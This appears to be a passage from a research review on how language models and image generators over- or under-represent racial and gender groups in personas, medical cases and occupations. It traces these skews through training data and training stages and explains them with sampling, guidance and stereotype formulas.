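In the US figures, the lower-class share is 21 percentage points higher among Black people than among White people. GPT-4o mini's profiles understated this gap, at 6 points when the prompts used names and 14 when they stated race. But when the prompts stated race, the profiles doubled the gap between Hispanic and White people, from 19 points in the US figures to 38.

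The results for names are less reliable, because the models may have responded to something narrower than race. GPT-4o mini portrayed 80% of the people with White names as Jewish, compared with a reference figure of about 3%, and the other three models produced similar results. Either the White names in the test were unusual, or the models associated them with something unusual.

Class labels can also miss stereotypes that appear elsewhere in a profile. When race was stated, GPT-4o mini described 64% of Black people as community organisers and 92% of Asian people as software engineers. Both jobs can be middle-class, but these shares are far from realistic.

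Studies of wording have also found that models associate Black people with hardship. In *Marked Personas* (2023), the words that distinguished ChatGPT's descriptions of White people included "middleclass" and "college", while those for Black people included "resilience" and "challenges". *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that LLaVA, a model that writes about pictures, often gave Black people a backstory about overcoming a difficult childhood. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reported that models inferred a working-class background from sentences in African American English. These findings show an association with poverty, but they don't measure what share of poor people a model would portray as Black.

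### Patients in medical cases

The evidence on race and illness is better, because many diseases have published statistics on who gets them. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 descriptions of patients with 18 conditions. Both are reasoning models from January 2025, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered ten versions of the prompt 100 times for every condition, and the prompts specified a US population.

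The reference figure for each condition was a group's published share of real patients with that condition. The gaps are in percentage points, though the researchers write them as percentages. The table gives the median gap across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
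| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

So for half of the conditions, o3-mini's share of Black patients was at least about 44 points too high. The surplus appeared in conditions that people associate with Black patients, such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. For some other conditions, both models wrote about too few Black patients. The medians therefore depend on which 18 conditions the test includes, so they don't show how the models portray illness in general.

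The method and the list of conditions come from an earlier study of GPT-4 by Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), which found a median gap of +15 for Black patients. The two newer models had larger gaps, although nobody tested all three side by side. Docking and colleagues note that their prompts, unlike the earlier ones, specified the United States, which should have brought the results closer to US statistics. The increase is therefore probably real, but two models aren't enough to show that reasoning caused it.

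DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning offers a possible clue. In a sample of 20 cases, the model justified its choice of patient by noting that a disease is "more prevalent in" some group, without giving figures. A disease can be more prevalent in a group that still makes up a minority of patients. As with the pronoun puzzles, though, the reason a model gives may not be why it made its choice.

*Through a Glass Darkly* (Andrew and Montalbano, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 20 exam-style cases about sickle cell disease, and all 20 patients were Black. The study gives a rate of one in 350 among Black newborns and one in 2,070 among all newborns. If 13.5% of newborns are Black, about 39 of the 48 newborns with the disease in every 100,000 would be Black, or 80%. The gap between the model's share and the real share is therefore roughly +20 percentage points. A model that matched the real share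 would produce 20 Black patients in a row only about 1% of the time.

Andrew and Montalbano then asked ChatGPT how common the disease is in other groups and had it write 20 more cases. The question made the patients more varied, but their demographics were no more accurate. Only five of the 20 were Black, a gap of −55 points. In cases of beta-thalassaemia, a blood disorder associated with Mediterranean people, all the patients had been Mediterranean before the question, and none were afterwards.

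Microsoft's Bing Image Creator had the opposite problem, showing Black people in only a quarter of its first pictures of sickle cell patients. When the prompt asked for a "standard patient", all the pictures showed Black people. The sample was tiny, but this is another case where a finding about text would not have held for pictures.

Confusing a group's rate of disease with its share of patients can also make a model look biased when it isn't. Agrawal (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, reports that Native Americans account for 21.2% of US cancer cases, but that ChatGPT and Bing Chat each included none in 100 general cancer cases. Native Americans are about 1% of the US population, so the 21.2% can't be right. It seems to come from adding up the cancer rates of five racial groups as if the groups were the same size. If the true share is about 1%, an accurate model would include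 no Native Americans in 100 cases about 37% of the time.

All these audits depend on the model stating a race, which human-written teaching cases often omit. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* examined such cases from two US universities and found that 77% of one set and 97% of the other left race out. The audits show which demographic details a model gives when a prompt asks for them, but not how often it would include them unprompted.

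Hardly any of this research connects illness with poverty. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of studies on AI-written teaching cases, mentions one study that looked at income. In that study, some models wrote about too many low-income patients and others about too few.

### Men in heart cases

Chatbots can underrepresent women when writing about heart disease, even if they overrepresent them when writing about work. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) compared cases written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o with US health statistics. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions.

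GPT-4 described 1,000 heart failure patients, and 901 of them were men. About half of real patients are men, so GPT-4 overstated the share of men by about 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points.

The heart failure result is a severe distortion but not amplification, because real patients don't lean towards either sex. For high blood pressure, GPT-4 reversed a slight real majority of women. Men are 49% of real patients but were 88% of the patients GPT-4 described. Heart attacks are a case of amplification, since men are about 61% of real patients and were 93% of those GPT-4o described.

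| Condition and model | Men in the cases | Men among real patients | Gap for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, GPT-4 | 90% | 50% | +40 |
| High blood pressure, GPT-4 | 88% | 49% | +39 |
| Heart attack, GPT-4o | 93% | 61% | +32 |

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 overall. GPT-4 wrote about too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 points. GPT-4o did so in 11, by an average of 19 points, and wrote about too many women in the other four, by an average of 17. But Krieger and colleagues deliberately chose major conditions and ones with real or perceived differences between the sexes, where they were most likely to find bias. A broader set of diseases might show smaller gaps.

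### Why a single bias score misleads

In Chen and colleagues' study, the share of women in GPT-4o's stories about workers was 19 points too high. In the model's heart attack cases, it was 32 points too low. The errors can run in opposite directions because a language model draws on different patterns for a story about a lawyer than for a patient with chest pain, rather than applying one fixed share of women everywhere.

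The gender imbalances in the two kinds of text may also have different causes, though neither study tested its explanation. Krieger and colleagues suggest that the models write about male patients more often because women have historically been underrepresented in writing and data on heart disease. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the surplus of women in their stories. If so, post-training may not have had the same effect on medical cases. Similarly, the surplus of women in pictures of a "person" disappeared when the prompt asked for a "competent person".

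The same model can show opposite gender skews on two fairly similar creative tasks. In Chen and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B overrepresented women among workers by 20 points. But when *The Personality Trap* (2026) had it invent people from answers to a personality test, most of them were men. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, while GPT-4o made 29% of the people non-binary.

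A single combined score can hide these gaps. Across all 15 heart conditions, including the four with too many women, GPT-4o's average gap for women was about −9 points. Averaging that with the +19 from the stories gives +5, which looks nearly balanced. If each of the 106 jobs and 15 conditions counts equally instead, the average is +15, because the tests covered more jobs than diseases. A medical school that wants GPT-4o to write cases about heart attacks would learn little from either average, since 927 of every 1,000 patients would be men.

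## Tracing the skew through training data and training stages

A model can exaggerate a stereotype relative to the real world just by reproducing a skew in its training text or images. Researchers can check this directly only when the training data is public, as it is for early versions of Stable Diffusion and for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. Most developers of commercial chatbots don't publish their training data, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

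### Poverty in US news

American news organisations over-represented Black people in pictures of the poor long before image generators existed. *Race and Poverty in America* (Gilens, 1996) examined every story about poverty that *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* published from 1988 to 1992. The 182 stories had pictures of 560 poor people whose race was identifiable, and 62% of them were Black, compared with 29% of poor Americans. In a random sample of 50 stories from evening television news, the figure was 65%.

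The magazines also linked race with idleness. About half of poor working-age Americans had a job, but only 15% of those pictured did. Among poor Black people of working age, 42% had a job, compared with 12% of those pictured. All 36 people pictured in stories about the "underclass" were Black, compared with 40% of those pictured in stories about job programmes, a more sympathetic subject.

Later studies found much the same. Van Doorn's *Pre- and Post-Welfare Reform Media Portrayals of Poverty in the United States* (2015) examined photographs published in the same three magazines between 1992 and 2010. Hot Air's *To the media, "black" is too often shorthand for "poor"* (2015) gives his overall figures, and Brooklyn Magazine's *Why Poor and Violent Equals Black* gives his figure for *Newsweek*'s welfare stories. Dixon's *A Dangerous Distortion of our Families* covered television, newspapers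 and websites in 2015 and 2016. The campaign groups Color Of Change and Family Story introduce the study and use it to press for changes in the news industry, but its results are close to those of the academic studies.

| Coverage | Black share shown | Real Black share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people in newsmagazines, 1988–92 (Gilens) | 62% | 29% | +33 points |
| Poor people on television news, 1988–92 (Gilens) | 65% | 29% | +36 |
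| Poor people in newsmagazines, 1992–2010 (van Doorn) | just over 50% | about 25% | about +25 |
| *Newsweek* welfare stories, 1992–2010 (van Doorn) | 80% | 38% | +42 |
| Poor families in news and opinion media, 2015–16 (Dixon) | 59% | 27% | +32 |
| Families on welfare in news and opinion media, 2015–16 (Dixon) | 60% | 42% | +18 |

Part of the reason may be convenience. Nieman Reports' *Media’s Role in Changing the Face of Poverty*, a review of a later book by Gilens, notes that many poor Black people live in neighbourhoods within easy reach of city newsrooms. But Black residents of poor city neighbourhoods made up only about 6% of poor Americans, so pictures taken there would be very unrepresentative of the poor.

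The coverage seems to have shaped what people believed. In a 1991 survey, the median guess was that half of poor Americans were Black. Gilens points out that guesses hardly varied by where people lived. In six states where Black people were 1% of the poor, including Idaho and Montana, respondents put the national figure at 47%, a number they can't have got from the poor people around them. An AI model depends even more on such coverage because it has no first-hand contact with poor people.

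None of the seven to ten pictures in the Washington Post's social services test showed a White person. A generator that copied the proportions in the news, without exaggerating them further, could have produced that result. In Dixon's sample, White families were 17% of the poor families shown, against 66% in reality. If Stable Diffusion XL drew White people 17% of the time, seven pictures would include none about 27% of the time, and ten pictures about 16% of the time. This doesn't prove that the generator copied the news proportions, because Dixon counted families in news stories, while the generator learned from captioned pictures of every kind. None of these studies counted the people in training pictures of social services.

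### What writers mention and what they leave out

Text can misrepresent proportions even if every sentence is true. Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume, a tendency known as reporting bias. Captions are more likely to mention a mechanic's sex when the mechanic is a woman, so counting only the captions that state a sex would overestimate the share of mechanics who are women.

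Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's training captions stated the person's sex for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 100 pictures of mechanics show 10 women and 90 men, about 7 of the women and 27 of the men will have captions that state their sex, so women are about 20% of that group. Among the other 66 pictures, about 3 show women, or 5%. The share of women therefore depends on which captions someone looks at, even though it is 10% across all the pictures.

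Women appeared in 40% of the training pictures of engineers with captions that stated a sex, compared with 10% of those with captions that didn't. Across all the occupations in the study, captions mentioned that someone was a woman less often for jobs whose pictures showed more women (a correlation of −0.46).

Reporting bias for sex is probably weaker in ordinary prose than in captions, because English pronouns indicate a person's sex whether or not it is surprising. Pronouns don't indicate race, so if journalists mention a food stamp recipient's race mainly when the person isn't White, a language model's training data will rarely describe recipients as White, no matter how many of them are. Reporting bias would then strengthen the stereotype about welfare, although it weakens the one about mechanics. This is a guess, since none of the studies here measured how often writers state the race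 of people on benefits.

### Women in OLMo's training text

Thaler and colleagues found too few women in male-dominated jobs in text from the web, whereas reporting bias alone would produce too many. They studied Dolma, the three-trillion-token text collection the Allen Institute assembled for its first OLMo models. Less than 2% of it is in languages other than English, and Western countries are heavily represented. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents, found the sentences that named the job, and counted gendered words such as "she", "his" and "husband" in them.

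Only 28 of the occupations leaned female, with homemaker the highest at 85%. The most likely explanation is that people write more about men in general. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to earlier research that the study cites. A surplus that large could easily outweigh writers' habit of pointing out women in unusual jobs.

The word counts are only a rough guide to the gender of the people doing each job in the text. In "The judge asked her to sit down", "her" refers to someone other than the judge. Counting such words pulls every job towards the general balance of male and female words, so the counts may understate the stereotypes in the text.

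### From base model to chatbot

The researchers then collected more than three million responses from three versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and the finished chatbot, which was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The table shows how far the average job was from an even split, on a scale where 0 is even and 0.5 is entirely one sex. It also shows how much women's share changed from their share in the training text.

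| Material | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| After preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The training text and the finished chatbot have the same average distance, 0.25, but the text mostly favours men and the chatbot over-represents women in most jobs.

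For the base model, part of the increase from 0.25 to 0.35 may come from how the researchers counted gendered words. In the training text, a sentence that contained "he" and "wife" added to both the male and the female totals, but the researchers discarded any model response that had words for both sexes. If every text about a male judge mentioned his wife once, the training text would seem to contain some female judges, but a model that copied it exactly would produce no countable responses about women. The base model didn't correct the skew in its training text, but how much it added is uncertain.

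The study's closest figures to the judge example are for legal jobs, a group of nine occupations that includes judge, lawyer and paralegal. The published distances and changes imply that women's average share of these jobs was about 31% in the training text, 23% in the base model, 53% after training on example answers and 75% in the finished chatbot. Rounding could put these estimates off by a percentage point or two. Women make up 34% of real judges, so if judges followed the average for legal jobs, the base model would portray too few of them as women and the chatbot far too many.

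Post-training did not add women evenly. This table shows the change in women's share from the training text for some groups of jobs.

| Jobs | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 points | +32 | +52 |
| Legal | −9 | +22 | +44 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

Scientists and lawyers became mostly women, while builders and mechanics remained mostly men. Audits of commercial chatbots found the same pattern, where the share of women rose but the ranking of jobs by that share stayed close to the stereotype.

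The post-training data gives some clues about the cause. In the example answers, 39% of the gendered associations with jobs were female, which is more balanced than most of the training text. In the preference data, the male skew was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the difference between the two sets matters more than the balance within either. A model can therefore learn to write about more women even when both sets mostly concern men. Thaler and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they did not test it by retraining the model on other data.

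Women's share rose by about 17 percentage points between the two post-trained versions. This comparison is more reliable than comparisons with the base model, which needed different prompts.

### The same question for OLMo 3

In October 2026, Gadhia and colleagues published a similar comparison for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They tested the base model and the model after each of three later training stages, which used example answers, preferences, and tasks with checkable answers. Each of the four versions wrote 2,400 stories about workers in 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary. The prompts did not specify the workers' sex.

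The table below gives the results as odds, the probability that the character is a woman divided by the probability that the character is a man. If a base model made half its characters women, the odds would be 1, and tripling the odds would raise women's share to 75%. The last column shows what women's share would become after each result for a job that started at 50%.

| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women's share, starting from 50% |
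|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After rewarded tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the increase came with the first stage. The estimates also rise at each later stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the later stages may have added little. The base model again needed its own prompt, but this time the wording was nearly the same as in the prompt for the other versions. This study is therefore better evidence about training on example answers, and the older one about preference training. Together they make a good case that post-training raises the share of women, at least in the Allen Institute's models.

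Post-training didn't change how the jobs ranked by share of female characters. The odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter, while post-training as a whole only tripled the odds. Tripling the odds for a job that started with 10% women raises the share to 25%, so a strongly male job stays mostly male.

Unlike its predecessor, OLMo 3 portrayed a higher share of women than the US workforce has, even before post-training. The base model did so for nearly all of the 84 jobs from which the researchers chose their 15. So it isn't a general rule that base models favour men and post-training reverses this. The prompts may account for some of the contrast, because the OLMo 3 prompt told the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender, while the older study used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". The training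 text also differed. By the time the Allen Institute trained OLMo 3, the web contained a great deal of chatbot writing, which may have passed on chatbots' tendency to write female characters. Neither study tested these explanations.

To find the source of the later increase, Gadhia and colleagues examined the example answers, a set of about 2.1 million requests and responses. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, making up 52% of all gendered words, which is much too small a surplus to account for odds that more than doubled. Most mentions of occupations were associated with men, which should have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

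This doesn't fully rule out the example answers as a source of the skew. For the occupations, the researchers classified the text of the users' requests, not the responses that the model was learning to imitate. A request might mention an engineer called David while the responses to other requests invent engineers called Sarah. A count across the whole set could also miss a strong preference for women in the stories, which are a small part of it. Classifying only the characters that the responses invent would be a better test.

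The researchers also had the models write stories about workers whose sex the prompt stated. Training on example answers made the content of stories about men more varied by about one standard deviation, but that of stories about women by only about a quarter of one. After the later stages, the difference in variety between the stories about women and the base model's was not statistically significant. Post-training led the model to write more female characters, but when the prompt specified the character's sex, it increased variety less in stories about women than in stories about men.

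### Captions and prompts in Stable Diffusion

Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared more skewed than their training pictures. Seshadri and colleagues argue that much of this apparent amplification comes from an unfair comparison, because the test prompts were short and never stated a sex, while about 60% of the training captions did.

The researchers compared the generated pictures with the training pictures for 62 occupations, using four prompts. For each occupation, they measured how far women's share was from 50% in the generated pictures, then subtracted the same measure for the training pictures. A positive result means the generator strengthened the skew. They left out occupations where the skew changed direction.

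They then repeated the calculation with training pictures whose captions were increasingly similar to the prompts. The figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and those for version 1.5 are slightly lower.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.6 points |
| Captions that don't state a sex | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.8 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.4 |
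| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

Selecting captions by wording helps because the same job title can refer to different roles. The training pictures for "president" included the heads of companies, a medical charity and a basketball team's front office, while the generator's pictures showed national leaders, often American ones. Comparing those two sets of pictures is a poor test of whether the generator exaggerates stereotypes.

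The last row of the table understates how much the generator amplifies the skew. When a caption stated a sex, the generated picture matched it 98% of the time, which left almost no room for amplification. For captions that didn't state one, amplification averaged 2.1 points, which is still small.

Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the original 12.6 points of amplification, but the result depended on the prompt. For prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", followed by a worker's occupation, amplification fell from 10.2 points to 1.1, and the remaining 1.1 could be chance. For those beginning "A portrait photo of", it fell only from 17.6 to 8.7. The researchers could not explain the remaining amplification, but it might come from CLIP, the separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts, whose training data is secret.

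These results considerably weaken the claim that Stable Diffusion intensifies the skew in its training data, but not the claim that it exaggerates the skew in the real world. Bloomberg compared the generated pictures of judges with actual American judges, so the gap of about 31 points it found doesn't depend on what the training captions contained. People who use image generators also tend to write short prompts that don't mention sex. If the training pictures with captions like that mostly show men, users will get mostly men, even though the full set of training pictures is more balanced. In that case, the skew comes from how people write captions, and the generator accurately reproduces it.

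The same objection applies to the OLMo 7B base model. Its prompts left the worker's sex open, while its training text included sentences that identified a judge as female or named a particular woman. The model's apparent amplification of 8.5 points might shrink or disappear if its output were compared only with training sentences that first mention a worker without giving a sex. Thaler and colleagues did not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether even this open model exaggerated the skew in its training text or mostly repeated it.

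## Why a model can exaggerate a base rate

Even a model that has learned exactly what share of judges are women can portray too few or too many judges as women, because other factors also affect its output. Researchers have described several ways this can happen precisely enough to express them as formulas and compare them with the audits. Most of the examples below assume a model that has correctly learned that 34% of judges are women, though a real model may start from a different share because its training data is skewed.

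### Always naming the majority

Suppose someone has to guess the sex of every judge on a long list, knowing only that 34% are women, and scores a point for each correct guess. If they guess "woman" at random for a fraction *g* of the list, the share they get right is on average:

0.34*g* + 0.66(1 − *g*) = 0.66 − 0.32*g*

If 34% of judges are women, random guesses that say "woman" 34% of the time will be correct about 55% of the time, while always guessing "man" will be correct 66% of the time. The most accurate way to guess each judge's gender therefore produces a list with no women.

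Developers usually score photo-labeling software on whether it labels each photo correctly, so guessing the more common label when a picture is unclear tends to raise the score. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, found that some of the exaggeration in such classifiers can't be removed without making them less accurate. Some was avoidable, because the usual training method gives too much weight to weak clues when training data is scarce. Dropping some of those clues reduced the bias without reducing accuracy.

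Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested when classifiers amplify a skew. They trained classifiers to sort small pictures into two classes and inverted some of the pictures to mark an artificial "group", so they could control how closely group and class were linked. The classifiers consistently amplified the link when group partly predicted class. They added nothing when the two were unrelated, nor, in the test with clothing pictures, when group fully determined class.

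In another experiment, Hall and colleagues varied how easy the group and the class were to recognise by blending a picture of each. The classifiers exaggerated the link between them when the group picture was much clearer, and weakened it when the class picture was clearer. A person's sex is often easier to see in a photograph than their job, so software that labels jobs may use sex as a shortcut. But an image generator gets the job from the prompt and doesn't have to recognise it, so these experiments are only loosely relevant to the judge test.

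The scoring is also different when a language model learns to predict the next word. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities instead of correct guesses. If women are 34% of the cases and the model gives them probability *s*, its average penalty is:

−[0.34 × ln(*s*) + 0.66 × ln(1 − *s*)]

The penalty is lowest, at 0.64, when *s* is 34%, and rises to 1.05 when *s* is 5%. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the proportions in its training text, and a model that draws words at random from its probabilities should roughly reproduce those proportions.

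A chatbot might correctly state that a third of judges are women and still make every judge in its stories the same sex. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly at random between options, the models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some choices, the odds in favour of one option were over a million to one, and raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave them at about 1,100 to one. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), Jang and colleagues found that this collapse grows at every stage of post-training, although the models can correctly describe the proportions they should produce.

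### Sharpening

A milder version of majority choice keeps some of the minority, as lowering a language model's temperature does. For a choice between two words with probabilities *p* and *q*, the new probability of the first word at temperature *T* is:

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + *q*^(1/*T*))

Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds *p*/*q* to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the odds of a female judge fall from 0.34/0.66 = 0.52 to 0.52² = 0.27, so the share of female judges falls from 34% to 21%.

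| Learned share of women | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.002% |
| 34% | 34% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.998% |

The 3.5% is close to the 3% that Bloomberg found, but this doesn't show that sharpening caused the shortage of female judges. A generator that had learned a share of 15% would also produce 3% with much weaker sharpening, equivalent to *T* = 0.5, and one that had learned a share of 3% would produce 3% without any sharpening.

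Results for several kinds of job are more informative, because sharpening should exaggerate both male and female majorities. In Contreras's test, Runway's Gen-4 showed women in 4% of its pictures of mostly male jobs, compared with 19% in the workforce. Sharpening with a power of about 2.2 produces that change. For the mostly female jobs, where women hold 83% of the posts, the same power gives 97%, and Gen-4 showed 96%. The fit is close, but the 4% is only one picture out of 25.

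Sharpening the real shares doesn't explain the average of all 13 generators. The exponent that turns the real 19% women in mostly male jobs into the observed 7% predicts 94% women in mostly female jobs, but the pictures showed 77.5%. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared five generators with US figures for 365 occupations and found a similar asymmetry. The generators almost always exaggerated male majorities. The Flux models also exaggerated female majorities more often than they reduced them, but the Stable Diffusion models reduced them more often. Sharpening can't produce the Stable Diffusion result.

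Direct tests in language models also give the temperature explanation limited support. Thaler and colleagues ran OLMo 7B at temperatures of 1 and 0.7 and with two settings that cut off unlikely words. These settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. Bias at ordinary settings therefore doesn't depend much on temperature. But the test covered a narrow range, since at 0.7 the temperature formula would reduce a share of 34% only to 28%.

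Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3 over a wider range of temperatures, from 0.2 to 1, and found that lower temperatures produced more female characters. Their estimate implies that the odds of a female character were roughly two and a half times as high at 0.2 as at 1. This could be ordinary sharpening, since the model already produced mostly women in many of the jobs. But the estimate combines all 15 jobs, so it doesn't show whether characters in the mostly male jobs became more often male at lower temperatures, as the formula predicts.

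The formula is also too simple for stories, where a model usually picks a name rather than a sex. Suppose 60% of a model's plumbers are men, spread evenly over twelve names, and 40% are women, split evenly between Elara and Sarah. Each man's name has a probability of 5% and each woman's name 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the women's share rises to 73%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives "Elara" as a typical name for Google's Gemma models and "Elias" for some others. If a model's favourite name is a woman's, favouring the most likely word could increase the share of women in mostly male jobs.

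### Guidance in image generators

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has no temperature setting of this kind, but a setting called guidance can have a similar effect. At each step of removing noise, the network makes one prediction using the prompt and another using an empty prompt. The generator then exaggerates the difference between the two so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. The guidance scale, *w*, sets the amount of exaggeration, with none at *w* = 1.

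Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the formula for whole pictures. If all pictures of women are treated as alike, and all pictures of men, it reduces to a rule about shares:

new share is proportional to *p* × (*p*/*b*)^(*w* − 1)

Here *p* is the group's share for the prompt without guidance, and *b* is its share for an empty prompt. If women are 34% of the judges generated without guidance and 50% of the people generated from an empty prompt, a guidance scale of 5 reduces women's share of the judges to 3.5%, the same as a temperature of 0.2 does.

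The result depends heavily on *b*. If women are only 40% of the people drawn for an empty prompt, the same scale leaves 16% of the judges as women. If they are 30%, guidance raises women's share of the judges to 52%, because women are then slightly more common in pictures of judges than in pictures drawn for an empty prompt. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt's pictures from other pictures, which may not be the majority's sex.

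In practice, Kim and colleagues found that ordinary generators drew more of the majority group as the guidance scale rose. They also found that the effect was smaller when the shares with and without the prompt were similar, as the formula predicts. Even a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had trained to draw balanced groups drifted away from its target when the scale changed. They therefore divide the total gap into two parts:

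total gap = (share at scale *w* − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

The first bracket is what guidance adds, and the second is the bias already in the model. For an ordinary generator, the reference scale is 1.

Guidance might also explain one result from the training data comparison by Seshadri and colleagues. For five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor), the majority sex in Stable Diffusion's pictures was the opposite of the one in its training pictures, whichever prompt the researchers used. Guidance can reverse a majority if the output for the empty prompt is itself skewed, whereas sharpening always leaves the majority in place. Nobody has tested whether guidance caused these reversals, and mismatched captions are another possible cause.

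### Distinctive groups

Sharpening poorly explains the results of the social services test. White people are the largest group of food stamp recipients, so sharpening the real shares should produce more of them, not fewer. Leaving out recipients of unknown race, sharpening with *T* = 0.5 would raise the white share in the Agriculture Department's figures from 43% to 52%.

A theory of human stereotypes gets the direction right. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, propose that people overestimate traits that distinguish a group from others, even when most of the group doesn't have them. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, for example, but that is far more than in most populations. The theory measures how distinctive a trait is by dividing its share in the group by its share in a comparison group. In one version, the share people believe in is:

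believed share is proportional to *p* × (*p*/*c*)^θ

Here *p* is the true share, *c* is the share in the comparison group, and θ sets how strongly distinctiveness distorts the belief. At θ = 0, the belief is accurate. If 2% of people elsewhere have red hair, the ratio for the Irish is 5. At θ = 1, someone would then believe that 38% of Irish people have red hair.

Applied to food stamps, with the US population as the comparison group, the formula gives these shares:

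| Group | Share of recipients | Share of population | Ratio | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.7% | 59.3% | 0.72 | 24.1% | 10.5% |
| Black | 31.0% | 13.5% | 2.30 | 55.9% | 77.8% |
| Everyone else | 26.3% | 27.2% | 0.97 | 20.0% | 11.7% |

Black people are a minority of food stamp recipients, but their share of recipients is about twice their share of the population. That is enough to make them the typical recipient in the distorted version. If a generator drew White people 10.5% of the time, a set of seven pictures would have a 46% chance of including no White people. The Washington Post's result is therefore consistent with the theory even if the generator's information about who receives food stamps is accurate.

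The formula is the same as the one for guidance, with θ = *w* − 1 and the empty prompt as the comparison group. An image generator may therefore have a built-in tendency to exaggerate the share of distinctive groups. This makes distinctiveness a more plausible explanation for the pictures than the psychology alone would. However, the shared formula doesn't show that the generator works like human memory, and the people it draws for an empty prompt are not a sample of the US population.

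The judge test of gender can't separate distinctiveness from sharpening, because men and women are about equally common and the two formulas therefore give nearly the same answer. Race is a better test because the Black and White populations differ so much in size. GPT-4o's guesses about who visits places associated with poverty implied that 26% of the Black and White people there are White, compared with 58% of Black and White food stamp recipients. In the distinctiveness formula, a θ of about 1.2 would produce that difference, while sharpening would raise the White share above 58%.

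Distinctiveness also seems to explain the surplus of Black patients in medical cases. DeepSeek-R1's stated reason is that a disease is more prevalent in some group, which corresponds to a high ratio.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned these associations from skewed text and pictures, as people might have too. Bordalo and colleagues cite Gilens's work on poverty as evidence that people exaggerate racial differences, but the news coverage he studied could have produced the same mistaken beliefs. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that how often people encounter something also affects what comes to mind.

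Their laboratory experiment avoids this problem. Participants saw a group of ordinary objects beside a comparison group. When the researchers changed only the comparison group, so that one type of object became distinctive of the first group, participants estimated that type to be more common in the first group. Frequency of exposure can't explain the shift, since the first group stayed the same. A similar experiment with invented groups would be a good way to test chatbots.

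The closest test so far concerns politics. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six language models to place the US parties on questions such as public versus private health insurance, then compared the answers with those of actual Democrats and Republicans. They summarised the exaggeration with a number γ:

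predicted Republican position = (1 + γ) × Republican average − γ × Democratic average

Suppose Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5. Human respondents, with an average γ of 0.44, would guess 4.9 for Republicans. GPT-4, with an average of 0.89, would guess 5.4, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini, both with an average of 1.66, would guess 6.2. All six models exaggerated the difference between the parties more than people did.

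The models clearly exaggerated real differences, but it is less clear that distinctiveness was the reason. When Jeoung and colleagues tested whether the most distinctive answers skewed the models' predictions, most models showed the expected effect for both parties, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 did not show it for Republicans. The results also varied between questions, often by more than the average effect.

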